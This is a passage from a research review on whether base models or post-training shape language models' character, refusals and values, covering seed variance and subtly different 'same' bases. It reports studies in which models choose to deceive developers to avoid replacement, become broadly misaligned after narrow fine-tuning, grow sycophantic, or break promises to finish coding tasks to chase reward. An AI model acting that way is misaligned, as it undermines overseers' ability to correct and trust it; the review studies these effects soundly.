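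Itzhak and colleagues checked their result on six fully fine-tuned models released by other developers. Three were built on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, and each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.096, while grouping them by data gave 0.014. This is useful support because Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design than OLMo and T5. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the correct division by base would score highest one time in ten by chance.

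### Bases that differ only in their training text

A cleaner test uses base models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive, but two later projects did it with small models.

*Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the training text about AI systems. One version's text included synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Every version then went through the same SFT and DPO. The test questions offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being replaced.

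| Misaligned choices (%) | Ordinary text | With added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 9 |
| After identical post-training | 34 | 9 |

The post-trained models in this comparison had a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Post-training didn't erase the difference between the bases, but its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have brought the models closer together. The researchers wrote the added documents to match the situations in these questions, but the difference between the bases was just as large on a second set of questions without matching documents, with 40 percent for one and 6 percent for the other.

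*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in what models value. The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. In some versions, about 10 percent of the documents contained a short first-person comment from an assistant with a fixed set of values. After giving all the models identical post-training, they ranked 16 values by how often each model favoured them in moral dilemmas. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while learning and creativity ranked highest in the others.

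The size of this advantage depended on the post-training data. The standard data had answers written in the same assistant's voice. When the researchers kept the prompts but used ordinary answers, the advantage shrank. Minder and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker and that post-training builds the assistant out of them. If so, a base model can have a disposition that appears only when post-training uses the right speaker.

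Both projects show that changing the pretraining text alone, with the same architecture, can alter a finished assistant's choices. They don't show how much ordinary base models differ, because both deliberately added unusual material to the text.

### How much preference data closes the gap

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how a difference between two base models shrinks as they are trained into reward models. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model. A bias in a reward model can pass to every assistant trained to earn its rewards.

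The researchers asked ten public reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and "freedom" scored highest in the Llama version and "love" in the Gemma version. The original pretrained models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, so the split began before post-training.

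Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It took about 100,000 pairs of answers to largely remove the gap, and it mattered little which of two collections the pairs came from. But 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but they let researchers check every possible answer.

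Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, extended the two-by-two design to include the training algorithm. They combined two models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO), making eight combinations. The models answered questions about white lies. In one, somebody has baked a bad cake and asks an expert how it tasted, and the model chooses the expert's reply from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". A formula from research on human politeness then estimates what the replies give weight to:

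value of a reply = *w*₁ × information given + *w*₂ × kindness to the listener + *w*₃ × impression made by the speaker

Qwen gave more weight to information and less to the speaker's impression than Llama did, with both datasets and both algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback also made both models more informative than training on HH-RLHF did. The effects of the base model and the dataset largely added together, so training moved both models in the same direction but they remained different.

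One measure, which rates from 0 to 1 how much the speaker wants to appear honest as opposed to kind, behaved differently. All four models trained with PPO ended at about 0.7. With DPO, Qwen ended close to 1 on either dataset, and Llama ended lower. So the algorithm can affect whether a difference between base models survives, even when the data are the same.

Murthy and colleagues started from chat versions, as Christian and colleagues did for their training experiments. So the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama in the politeness test could come from their makers' post-training as well as from pretraining. The reward-model study mostly avoids this uncertainty because it also found the difference in the pretrained models.

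### Training one character into three models

Maiya and colleagues got a very different result when they trained models to have a chosen character. They wrote descriptions of eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. Each description has about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona, for instance, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. They used each description to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, producing 33 models.

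The first of the two training stages was *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the persona description in its instructions. The student answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Every pair of answers therefore contrasted the desired character with the student's existing one, which gave the training a very consistent direction.

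In the second stage, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as diary entries and encyclopedia articles about itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training the student on this material with SFT made its character more stable. To test this, the researchers let the original model answer first, asked the trained one to continue, and used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after distillation to 0.95 after both stages for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

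Maiya and colleagues compared the characters of three models by ranking about 150 traits from each model's forced choices between them. The models differed clearly before persona training. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable. The average *rank correlation* between their trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.87 after all three learned the loving persona.

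So one recipe removed most of the difference in trait preferences between models from three companies. But these models were chat releases, so the differences included the effects of each company's post-training. The experiment shows that new training can override the manner of a finished assistant.

The rise to 0.87 may also overstate how alike the models became. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the answers the students learned from and judged which trait each test answer expressed. If the students picked up GLM's particular way of sounding gentle, GLM might detect it more easily than a person would. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model judges could make the results circular, and recommend repeating the test with human raters and other judges.

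Noise could also explain part of the rise in correlation. Before training, most traits had ratings close to the average, so small errors could easily change their order and lower the correlation between models. Training spread the ratings out, which made their order more reliable. The rise in correlation could therefore overstate how much the models' underlying preferences converged. Testing each model twice before training and twice after would show how large this effect is.

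### Similar characters from different companies

Models from different companies may also resemble one another, even when they weren't trained as part of the same experiment. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) gave nearly the same forced-choice test to nine models from nine developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model made 10,256 choices among 144 traits. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across all 36 pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64.

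| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.831 |
| Average of the nine models' pairs | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini | 0.636 |

Krishna and colleagues consider it highly likely that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share a base, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If they do, GPT-5.1 resembles another company's model more than it resembles a model built on its own base. Similar character is therefore weak evidence of a shared base, because anyone matching models by their trait rankings would pick the wrong pair.

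Much of the agreement is on traits that almost any assistant would choose or avoid. All the models favoured traits such as structured and methodical, and all ranked foolish and sycophantic among the bottom 15. The standard deviation of a typical trait's rank across models was about 9 places for the top traits and about 23 for traits ranked 51st to 100th. Within that middle group, the models differed most on traits of style, such as poetic, contemplative and playful. These middle traits are more useful for telling models apart than the overall correlation.

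Trait rankings can also change greatly between versions. "Poetic" fell from 29th in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. If the two models share a base, later training must have caused these changes, but that training could have included further pretraining as well as post-training.

This study again used GLM 4.5 Air as the judge. Krishna and colleagues left out other GLM models because a judge may favour text like its own. This concern applies more strongly to Maiya's students, which had learned from GLM's answers. In the nine-model study, GLM might label almost any tidy answer "structured", which would make all the models look alike.

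According to the paper, the companies' models might have converged because the companies train on similar text, hire from overlapping groups of annotators and work under similar safety constraints. The trait test can't separate these causes, so the common profile could come partly from similar bases and partly from similar post-training.

### When training overrides the base

The results on biases and personas are compatible because the training data had different aims. Tulu-2 and Flan are datasets for training models to follow instructions and complete tasks. Few of their examples are likely to reward resistance to framing or anchoring, so fine-tuning on them is unlikely to change those biases consistently. In the persona experiment, every preference pair pushed the model towards a particular manner, which the researchers then measured. This strong, consistent training made the models alike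 in that manner.

Social stereotypes also seem to persist when training doesn't focus on them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities models gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences grew mainly in the first 7 percent of pretraining. It then stayed fairly level through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype. The test measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, so an assistant could learn not to voice a stereotype and still get the same score.

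Post-training can change a model in ways its developers didn't intend. Training on Tulu-2 produced loss aversion in both OLMo and T5, and training on WildChat and Alpaca changed models' political stances, though nobody intended either effect. The change probably depends on how many examples there are and how consistently they push in one direction. The reward models fit this account, since the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of preference pairs grew.

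Models can also become more alike in manner while still differing in substance. Maiya and colleagues trained the three models to adopt a misaligned persona that gives plausible but misleading advice, and tested them on school science questions before and after the training.

| Correct answers (%) | Original | Misaligned persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.0 | 49.3 |
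| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0 | 52.7 |

All three models started at almost the same level, but Llama lost 17 points and Qwen only 6. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The effect of the same persona recipe evidently depended on the starting model.

Running Itzhak and colleagues' 32 bias tests on the 33 persona models would test the whole account directly. If training on manner leaves other habits unchanged, the sarcastic, loving and poetic versions of Llama should still share one pattern of biases, and the Qwen versions another. If models with the same persona shared a pattern instead, character training would affect a model's judgment much more than its training examples suggest.

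## How much character varies when the same training is repeated

Training a model twice on the same data with the same settings doesn't produce the same model. In December 2023, while users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, OpenAI wrote that such runs can produce models that differ significantly in personality, writing style, refusals and political bias, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared training chat models to training puppies, according to Fortune (2024). An OpenAI developer known as Roon similarly said that a model's personality can shift with every run, according to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*.

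These statements included no figures, and they gave OpenAI a convenient explanation for changes that users disliked. Researchers have since repeated training runs and measured how much the results vary. The variation is large enough to make small differences between sibling models unreliable, but large differences usually persist across runs.

### What a seed changes

The seed affects training mainly by setting the order of the examples, which matters because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights whatever the seed, but LoRA adds new weights, some of which start at random values that depend on the seed. In reinforcement learning, chance also affects which answers the model writes, and so which answers training can reward.

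When researchers measure a trait, their score includes three kinds of noise:

- **Sampling noise** comes from the test. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and any test uses only some of the possible questions.
- **Fine-tuning noise** comes from the seed of the post-training run.
- **Pretraining noise** comes from the seed of the run that produced the base model.

If the three are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

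variance of a score = pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance + (sampling variance of one answer ÷ number of answers)

Asking more questions reduces only the last term. Sibling models share one pretraining run, so pretraining noise can't by itself explain a difference between them. Pretraining noise matters when researchers compare different bases, or expect a recipe to have the same effect on a new base.

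### Refusals

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) separated sampling noise from fine-tuning noise in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing questions about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, using a different seed each time. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call harmfulness.

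The study measured sampling noise alone by testing one model five times at a temperature of 0.7. It measured fine-tuning noise alone by comparing the five models fine-tuned with different seeds at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Comparing those five models at 0.7 measured both kinds of noise together.

At a temperature of 0.7, four passes through Dolly gave Llama a harmfulness of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This was the largest gap among many combinations, so the typical gap was smaller. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain all 9 points, because with 440 requests it would make the highest and lowest of five scores differ by less than 5 points on average.

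The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. Llama was more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have found the opposite.

### A run that went wrong

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe discovering this problem late in a project to train models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks improving their data in response to small changes in test scores. Then they trained one version of a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed.

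| Seed | Average score (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The three average scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Every effect the team was trying to explain was smaller than that range, and the extra runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written. The models answered the same 1,000 questions with no randomness in word choice, so the spread came from training. The usual error bar for a test of this length is ±3.4 points, which covers only the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos judge that the variation from training is roughly twice that.

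Two of the runs gave almost the same result and the third was far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than steady random variation. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model began to answer "unknown" instead. The failure affected more than ability, since it also made the model less likely to commit to an answer, and that tendency is close to what tests of character measure.

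Other habits were stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the seed affects accuracy much more than it affects behaviour such as language and length. But the rate of one behaviour, leaving out the requested final line, ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Perhaps a habit is more stable when nearly every training example teaches it, as with reasoning in Greek, than when the examples teach it weakly.

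### Opinions, biases and misalignment

The best evidence on expressed values comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers. They repeated the training with three seeds for three base models and five sequences of training methods. Agreement with one group, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076. DPO gave the most repeatable results, while GRPO may have added randomness because it relies on sampled answers.

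This spread is small compared with the effect of the training data, which moved Llama's agreement with Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99, but large compared with the differences people often notice between chatbots. Two models that score 0.55 and 0.50 could easily come from two runs of the same training.

Itzhak and colleagues also used three seeds per recipe in their experiments on 32 cognitive biases. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did, though the comparison is rough because bias scores run from −1 to 1 and test scores from 0 to 1. Some biases were consistent across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

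Itzhak and colleagues then averaged each bias over the three seeds. The correlation between these averages and the biases of the developers' original models was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In more than two-thirds of cases, the repeated runs either reproduced the direction of the original bias or showed no statistically significant difference from it. The agreement was imperfect partly because of chance and partly because the researchers' training differed from the developers'. Each original model is also a single run, so chance affects its biases too.

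Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the training data never shows the behaviour directly. Fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots results for GPT-4o with three seeds for each set of advice. Misalignment appeared after training on incorrect advice but not on correct advice, so the effect doesn't depend on a single run.

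Training runs can look more different than they are when researchers sample too few test answers from each. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models with different learning schedules and found that the differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers. Some of the apparent variation was therefore sampling noise.

The figures on sycophancy are harder to interpret. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with deliberately trained faults and trained them further to make their answers more consistent. One method raised sycophancy by an average of 7.8 points, but the standard deviation across about 25 runs was 16.8. Those runs combine five models with five seeds each, so much of the spread could come from differences between the models. Because of this variation, the paper relies more on whether a change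 has the same direction across runs than on its average size.

None of these studies repeated the training and then scored traits such as warmth or humour, so their figures are only an indirect guide to how much such traits might vary.

### When pretraining is repeated

Repeating pretraining costs far more than repeating post-training, so the evidence comes from small models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Suzuki, Ri and Takase trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed. The models then continued a million openings from web pages, and a classifier correctly identified which model had written each text 46.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

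A simpler classifier that only counted words did almost as well, at 44.5 percent, so the models differed mainly in how often they used particular words. When only the starting weights changed and the data order stayed the same, the better classifier's accuracy fell to 39.9 percent. These differences are faint compared with those between models from six different developers, which the same kind of classifier identified correctly 85 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right one time in six.

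Larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of Pythia models, a public family with several pretraining runs at each size. Late in training, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions were most similar for common words and grammatical words such as "the", and least similar for rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. But the largest model compared had 410 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

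Two base models can also look equally good but respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 tiny models on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code number, so the models had to infer the map from the statements. Only the starting weights and the data order differed between runs. The final losses, which measure prediction error, were all within a 5 percent band.

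Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training questions, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two regions. The pretraining seed had a visible effect only on the mixed questions, where accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On new questions of the kind used in training, the typical model scored 0.89, and models that scored low on the mixed questions did just as well as those that scored higher.

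To compare the influence of the two seeds, the researchers fine-tuned some of the pretrained models many times and calculated:

share due to the pretraining seed = variation between the pretrained models' averages ÷ total variation

The share was 89.9 percent for seven pretrained models with 14 fine-tuning runs each, and 73.6 percent for 43 models with 10 runs each. The second figure is the better estimate because Yang and Park picked the 43 models at random. They chose the seven to cover the whole range from best to worst, which increases the variation between them.

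A good result also couldn't be traced to the starting weights or the data order alone. The researchers took ten runs and paired each run's starting weights with the other runs' data orders. How well a run had originally done didn't predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other weights.

A small check with real language models gave a similar result. Yang and Park used two sizes of Pythia model, with ten models of each size that differed only in their pretraining seed. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, then tested whether the models could combine two facts, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city belongs to. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. Each figure comes from one fine-tuning run, so part of the spread is fine-tuning noise.

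These experiments are suggestive, but they score right and wrong answers to questions deliberately left out of the fine-tuning data, rather than measuring character. Yang and Park's models differed much less on questions they were trained on directly, and post-training for an assistant directly covers many kinds of conversation. Chance differences in pretraining are therefore more likely to matter for behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including emergent misalignment. Researchers could test this by giving the ten Pythia models the same character training and measuring their traits.

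If chance differences between pretraining runs do affect character, they would affect comparisons between bases more than comparisons between siblings. The "base effect" that separates OLMo from T5, for example, includes the chance variation in one pretraining run for each. Siblings share a pretraining run, but chance variation in that run could still determine how strongly a recipe affects them both.

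### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one sibling refuses 40 percent of borderline requests and another refuses 30 percent, and each comes from a single training run. Suppose also that repeated runs of either recipe have a standard deviation *σ* of 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment. With *n* runs per recipe, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = *σ* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

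With one run each, the standard error of the gap is 6.2 points. The 10-point gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the gap would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 12.2 points.

Adding more requests would barely reduce the uncertainty. With 500 requests, sampling noise in each score has a standard deviation of at most about 2.1 points, which raises the standard error of the difference to 6.9. Using 50,000 requests would reduce it to 6.2, while training one more model with each recipe and keeping the 500 requests would reduce it to 4.9.

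A researcher planning an experiment needs a wider margin, because a real difference of 12.2 points would produce a measured gap above the threshold only about half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs needed to detect a real difference *Δ* nine times out of ten:

runs per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × *σ* ÷ *Δ*)²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting the largest effect from a single comparison, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The researchers did not have the resources for either.

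The next table gives the smallest real difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect, calculated by rearranging the formula. The first and last columns of results use the lowest and highest standard deviations from Liu and colleagues, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Runs per recipe | *σ* = 1.2 points | *σ* = 4.4 points | *σ* = 7.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 20.2 | 34.8 |
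| 3 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The calculation assumes that we know *σ*, but we rarely do. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could say only that it was probably between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Detecting the effect of 6.3 points would take 3 runs per recipe at the low end of that range and about 400 at the high end. The formula also assumes that scores vary evenly around an average. If one run in three fails badly, as one of theirs may have, a set of three runs could easily include no failures or two.

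A recent experiment on OpenAI's o3 shows how run-to-run noise can affect a published result. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints of o3 on invented documents. Some documents said that the program grading the model rewards finishing the task, and others said that it rewards honesty. The researchers then measured how often each model broke an explicit promise to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint did so 87 percent of the time after training on the documents about finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after training on those about honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

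Each figure came from one fine-tuned model and about 300 test answers, and the published error bars cover only sampling error. The late checkpoint's 78-point gap would remain clear under any standard deviation in the table. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap is more than four standard errors if we count only sampling error, but just over two if runs also vary by 4.4 points. The true variation between runs may be smaller, since five reruns with different seeds gave closely matching results.

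### Commercial models from a single run

Outsiders studying commercial models have to take *σ* from experiments like these. The largest safety difference between R1 and V3, a gap of almost 50 points in unsafe answers to jailbreaks, is large enough to trust under any value in the table. The gap on direct questions was only 7.6 points, which would be convincing if runs varied by 1.2 points but not if they varied by 4.4. DeepSeek's recipes may therefore differ little in their effect on answers to direct questions.

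Similarly, the experimental Maverick's slightly less evasive tone could be an accident of one run, unlike its much greater length and enthusiasm.

A standard deviation taken from other models' repeated training runs could be too high or too low for a commercial model. Most of the measurements come from short training runs, often with LoRA, on models with fewer than 40 billion weights. Commercial training uses much more data, which may make its results more repeatable, but it also has several stages, and the random choices in each could make the results less repeatable.

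The selection effect that inflates leaderboard scores can also apply to seeds. If a developer runs the same recipe with five seeds and releases the model with the fewest refusals, that model's refusal rate would be about 5 points below the recipe's average when *σ* is 4.4.

Only the developers can directly measure how much character varies between repeats of the same training, and doing so is expensive. For the larger Olmo 3 model, five repeats of post-training would take almost as long as pretraining did. Repeating the recipe on a smaller model, or repeating only its last stage, would cost much less and at least give outsiders a published figure to use.

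## When "the same base" is not quite the same

Repeated runs show how much chance affects post-training. Comparisons between sibling models also assume that the models started from the same weights, but people use "the same base" loosely. It can mean one exact file of weights, or only a model name that covers several checkpoints with different training. A company can also sell one set of weights under two names, as products that behave differently.

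At least six things can differ between models that supposedly share a base:

- **Continued pretraining** is further text prediction on a base that was already usable. The InternLM2 release that looks like the family's base had received some.
- **Mid-training** can matter even when post-training is identical. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models that saw certain documents about AI only at this stage behaved differently from models that saw them throughout.
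- **The final window** is the last stretch of text before post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, changed only this stretch and found that it affected how many refusals a model later lost.
- **The checkpoint** matters because developers save many copies of a model during pretraining. In the same experiments, a small OLMo 2 model refused about 57 percent of harmful requests when post-training started from an early checkpoint, and about 85 percent when it started from a late one.
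- **Distillation** brings in another model's habits, as when the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones.
- **Parts outside the weights** include system prompts, chat templates and safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards.

### Six branches of one small model

Lu and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the number already used. Each copy was trained on text from a different source: educational web pages, web text chosen by another filter, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions.

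All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The same DPO followed, on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. This preference data rewards helpful answers, and the models lost many of their refusals as a side effect. The researchers call this loss *refusal erosion*:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the next stage

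The measure separates how often a model initially refuses from how much of that tendency it keeps. The next table gives averages over three sets of harmful requests and three post-training seeds, and includes a copy that skipped the extra window.

| Final window | Refused after SFT (%) | Refused after DPO (%) | Refusal erosion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 49.8 | 37.8 |
| Web pages | 89.5 | 57.3 | 32.2 |
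| Safety text | 88.2 | 64.2 | 24.0 |

After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The safety branch refused slightly less, so a higher starting refusal rate can't explain its smaller loss. Someone who knew only that both models came from one OLMo checkpoint would probably attribute the final gap to post-training, although the post-training was identical.

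The gap varies widely by test. On XSTest-unsafe, the web branch lost 51.9 points and the safety branch lost 35.7, and this test accounts for about two-thirds of the average difference. On AdvBench, the gap was only 3.3 points. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning. A separate classifier based on meaning gave the same label in 97 to 99 percent of cases, so the choice of phrases doesn't explain the result.

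The safety text preserved a general readiness to refuse. The safety branch refused even harmless and borderline requests more often, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the branches' answers.

The content of the window mattered. The mathematics and the second kind of web text gave no protection against refusal erosion. The writing about how AI should behave also gave no protection overall, although it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the model can't have kept its refusals just by copying such phrases. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, which is hard to explain because it had nothing to do with safety.

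### Order, reinforcement learning and scale

Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders, to test whether the safety text had to come last. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 in the branch trained on it first, so the later web text had removed the protection.

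The difference between the web and safety branches also appeared with reasoning RL. Trained with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task involved harmful requests. DeepSeek's published tests left open whether reasoning RL had weakened R1's caution. These results show that such a side effect is possible, although a tiny model trained on arithmetic is a distant comparison.

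On Pythia 1B, a model from another developer, the web branch lost 25.3 points under DPO and the safety branch lost 10.5. When the preference data came from human votes on Chatbot Arena, the web branch still lost more, but by a smaller margin (9.1 points versus 6.8). The three seeds cover only post-training, so they don't measure how much a window's effect would vary if the researchers trained it again. But the researchers had to train new windows for the order test and the Pythia models, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

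When the researchers kept the window at 500 million tokens but started from later checkpoints, the window became a tiny share of training and the protection almost disappeared.

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of them (%) | Refusal saved by safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02 | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099 | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125 | 0.5 |

The first figure is slightly higher than the gap in the earlier table because it includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. The middle figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could be zero.

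Most commercial models were trained on trillions of tokens, so 500 million more would probably do little to their refusals. But real mid-training is much larger. Olmo 3's was about 1.7 percent of the size of its main pretraining collection, which is above the share that had a clear effect here. Much of it was mathematics, which did not protect refusals in the OLMo 2 experiment, but a developer who put safety text in a stage of that size might see a larger effect.

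Lu and colleagues also looked for changes in sycophancy, persona and values, and found no reliable ones. The branches' ranking on sycophancy changed when the researchers scored the same questions differently, and the persona and value scores moved in no consistent direction. These measurements were too unstable to rule out a small effect on character, but they do show that the result for refusals doesn't automatically extend to other traits.

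### Documents seen early, late or throughout

*Alignment Pretraining* directly compares models that saw the same kind of text at different stages of training. Some versions saw synthetic documents about AI throughout pretraining, some only in mid-training (the last 9 percent of base training), and some only in a final billion tokens. The documents showed AI systems behaving well in some versions and badly in others. All versions then received identical SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each version chose a misaligned action after post-training, with no system prompt.

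| Added documents | Base model (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9 | 13 |
| Good behaviour, mid-training only | 6 | 24 |
| Good behaviour, final billion tokens | 1 | 15 |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Bad behaviour, mid-training only | 67 | 45 |
| Bad behaviour, final billion tokens | 74 | 46 |

Two of these models differ only in their final billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of their training, and half of those tokens were the same kind of ordinary text. Yet one base model chose the misaligned action 1 percent of the time and the other 74 percent. Identical post-training narrowed the gap to 31 percentage points. So a very small share of training can have a large effect when its text is directly about the behaviour being tested. The safety text in the OLMo 2 experiment had a less direct effect, changing how the model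 responded to later training.

A base model's score is also an unreliable guide to the finished model. The version trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining scored worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They trained each version only once, so the 8-point advantage could be due to chance. The gap between the good and bad versions is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

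Post-training removed most of the differences in personality scores. Before it, the added documents had changed the models' scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy on TRAIT, the scenario test that Lee and colleagues applied to Tülu 2, but had hardly affected scores on the five standard traits. Ordinary assistant training probably affects how manipulative or callous a model sounds in everyday situations, but the safety examples used here barely covered an AI deceiving its developers. That could explain why the differences in misaligned choices lasted longer.

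### A difference that needs the right post-training

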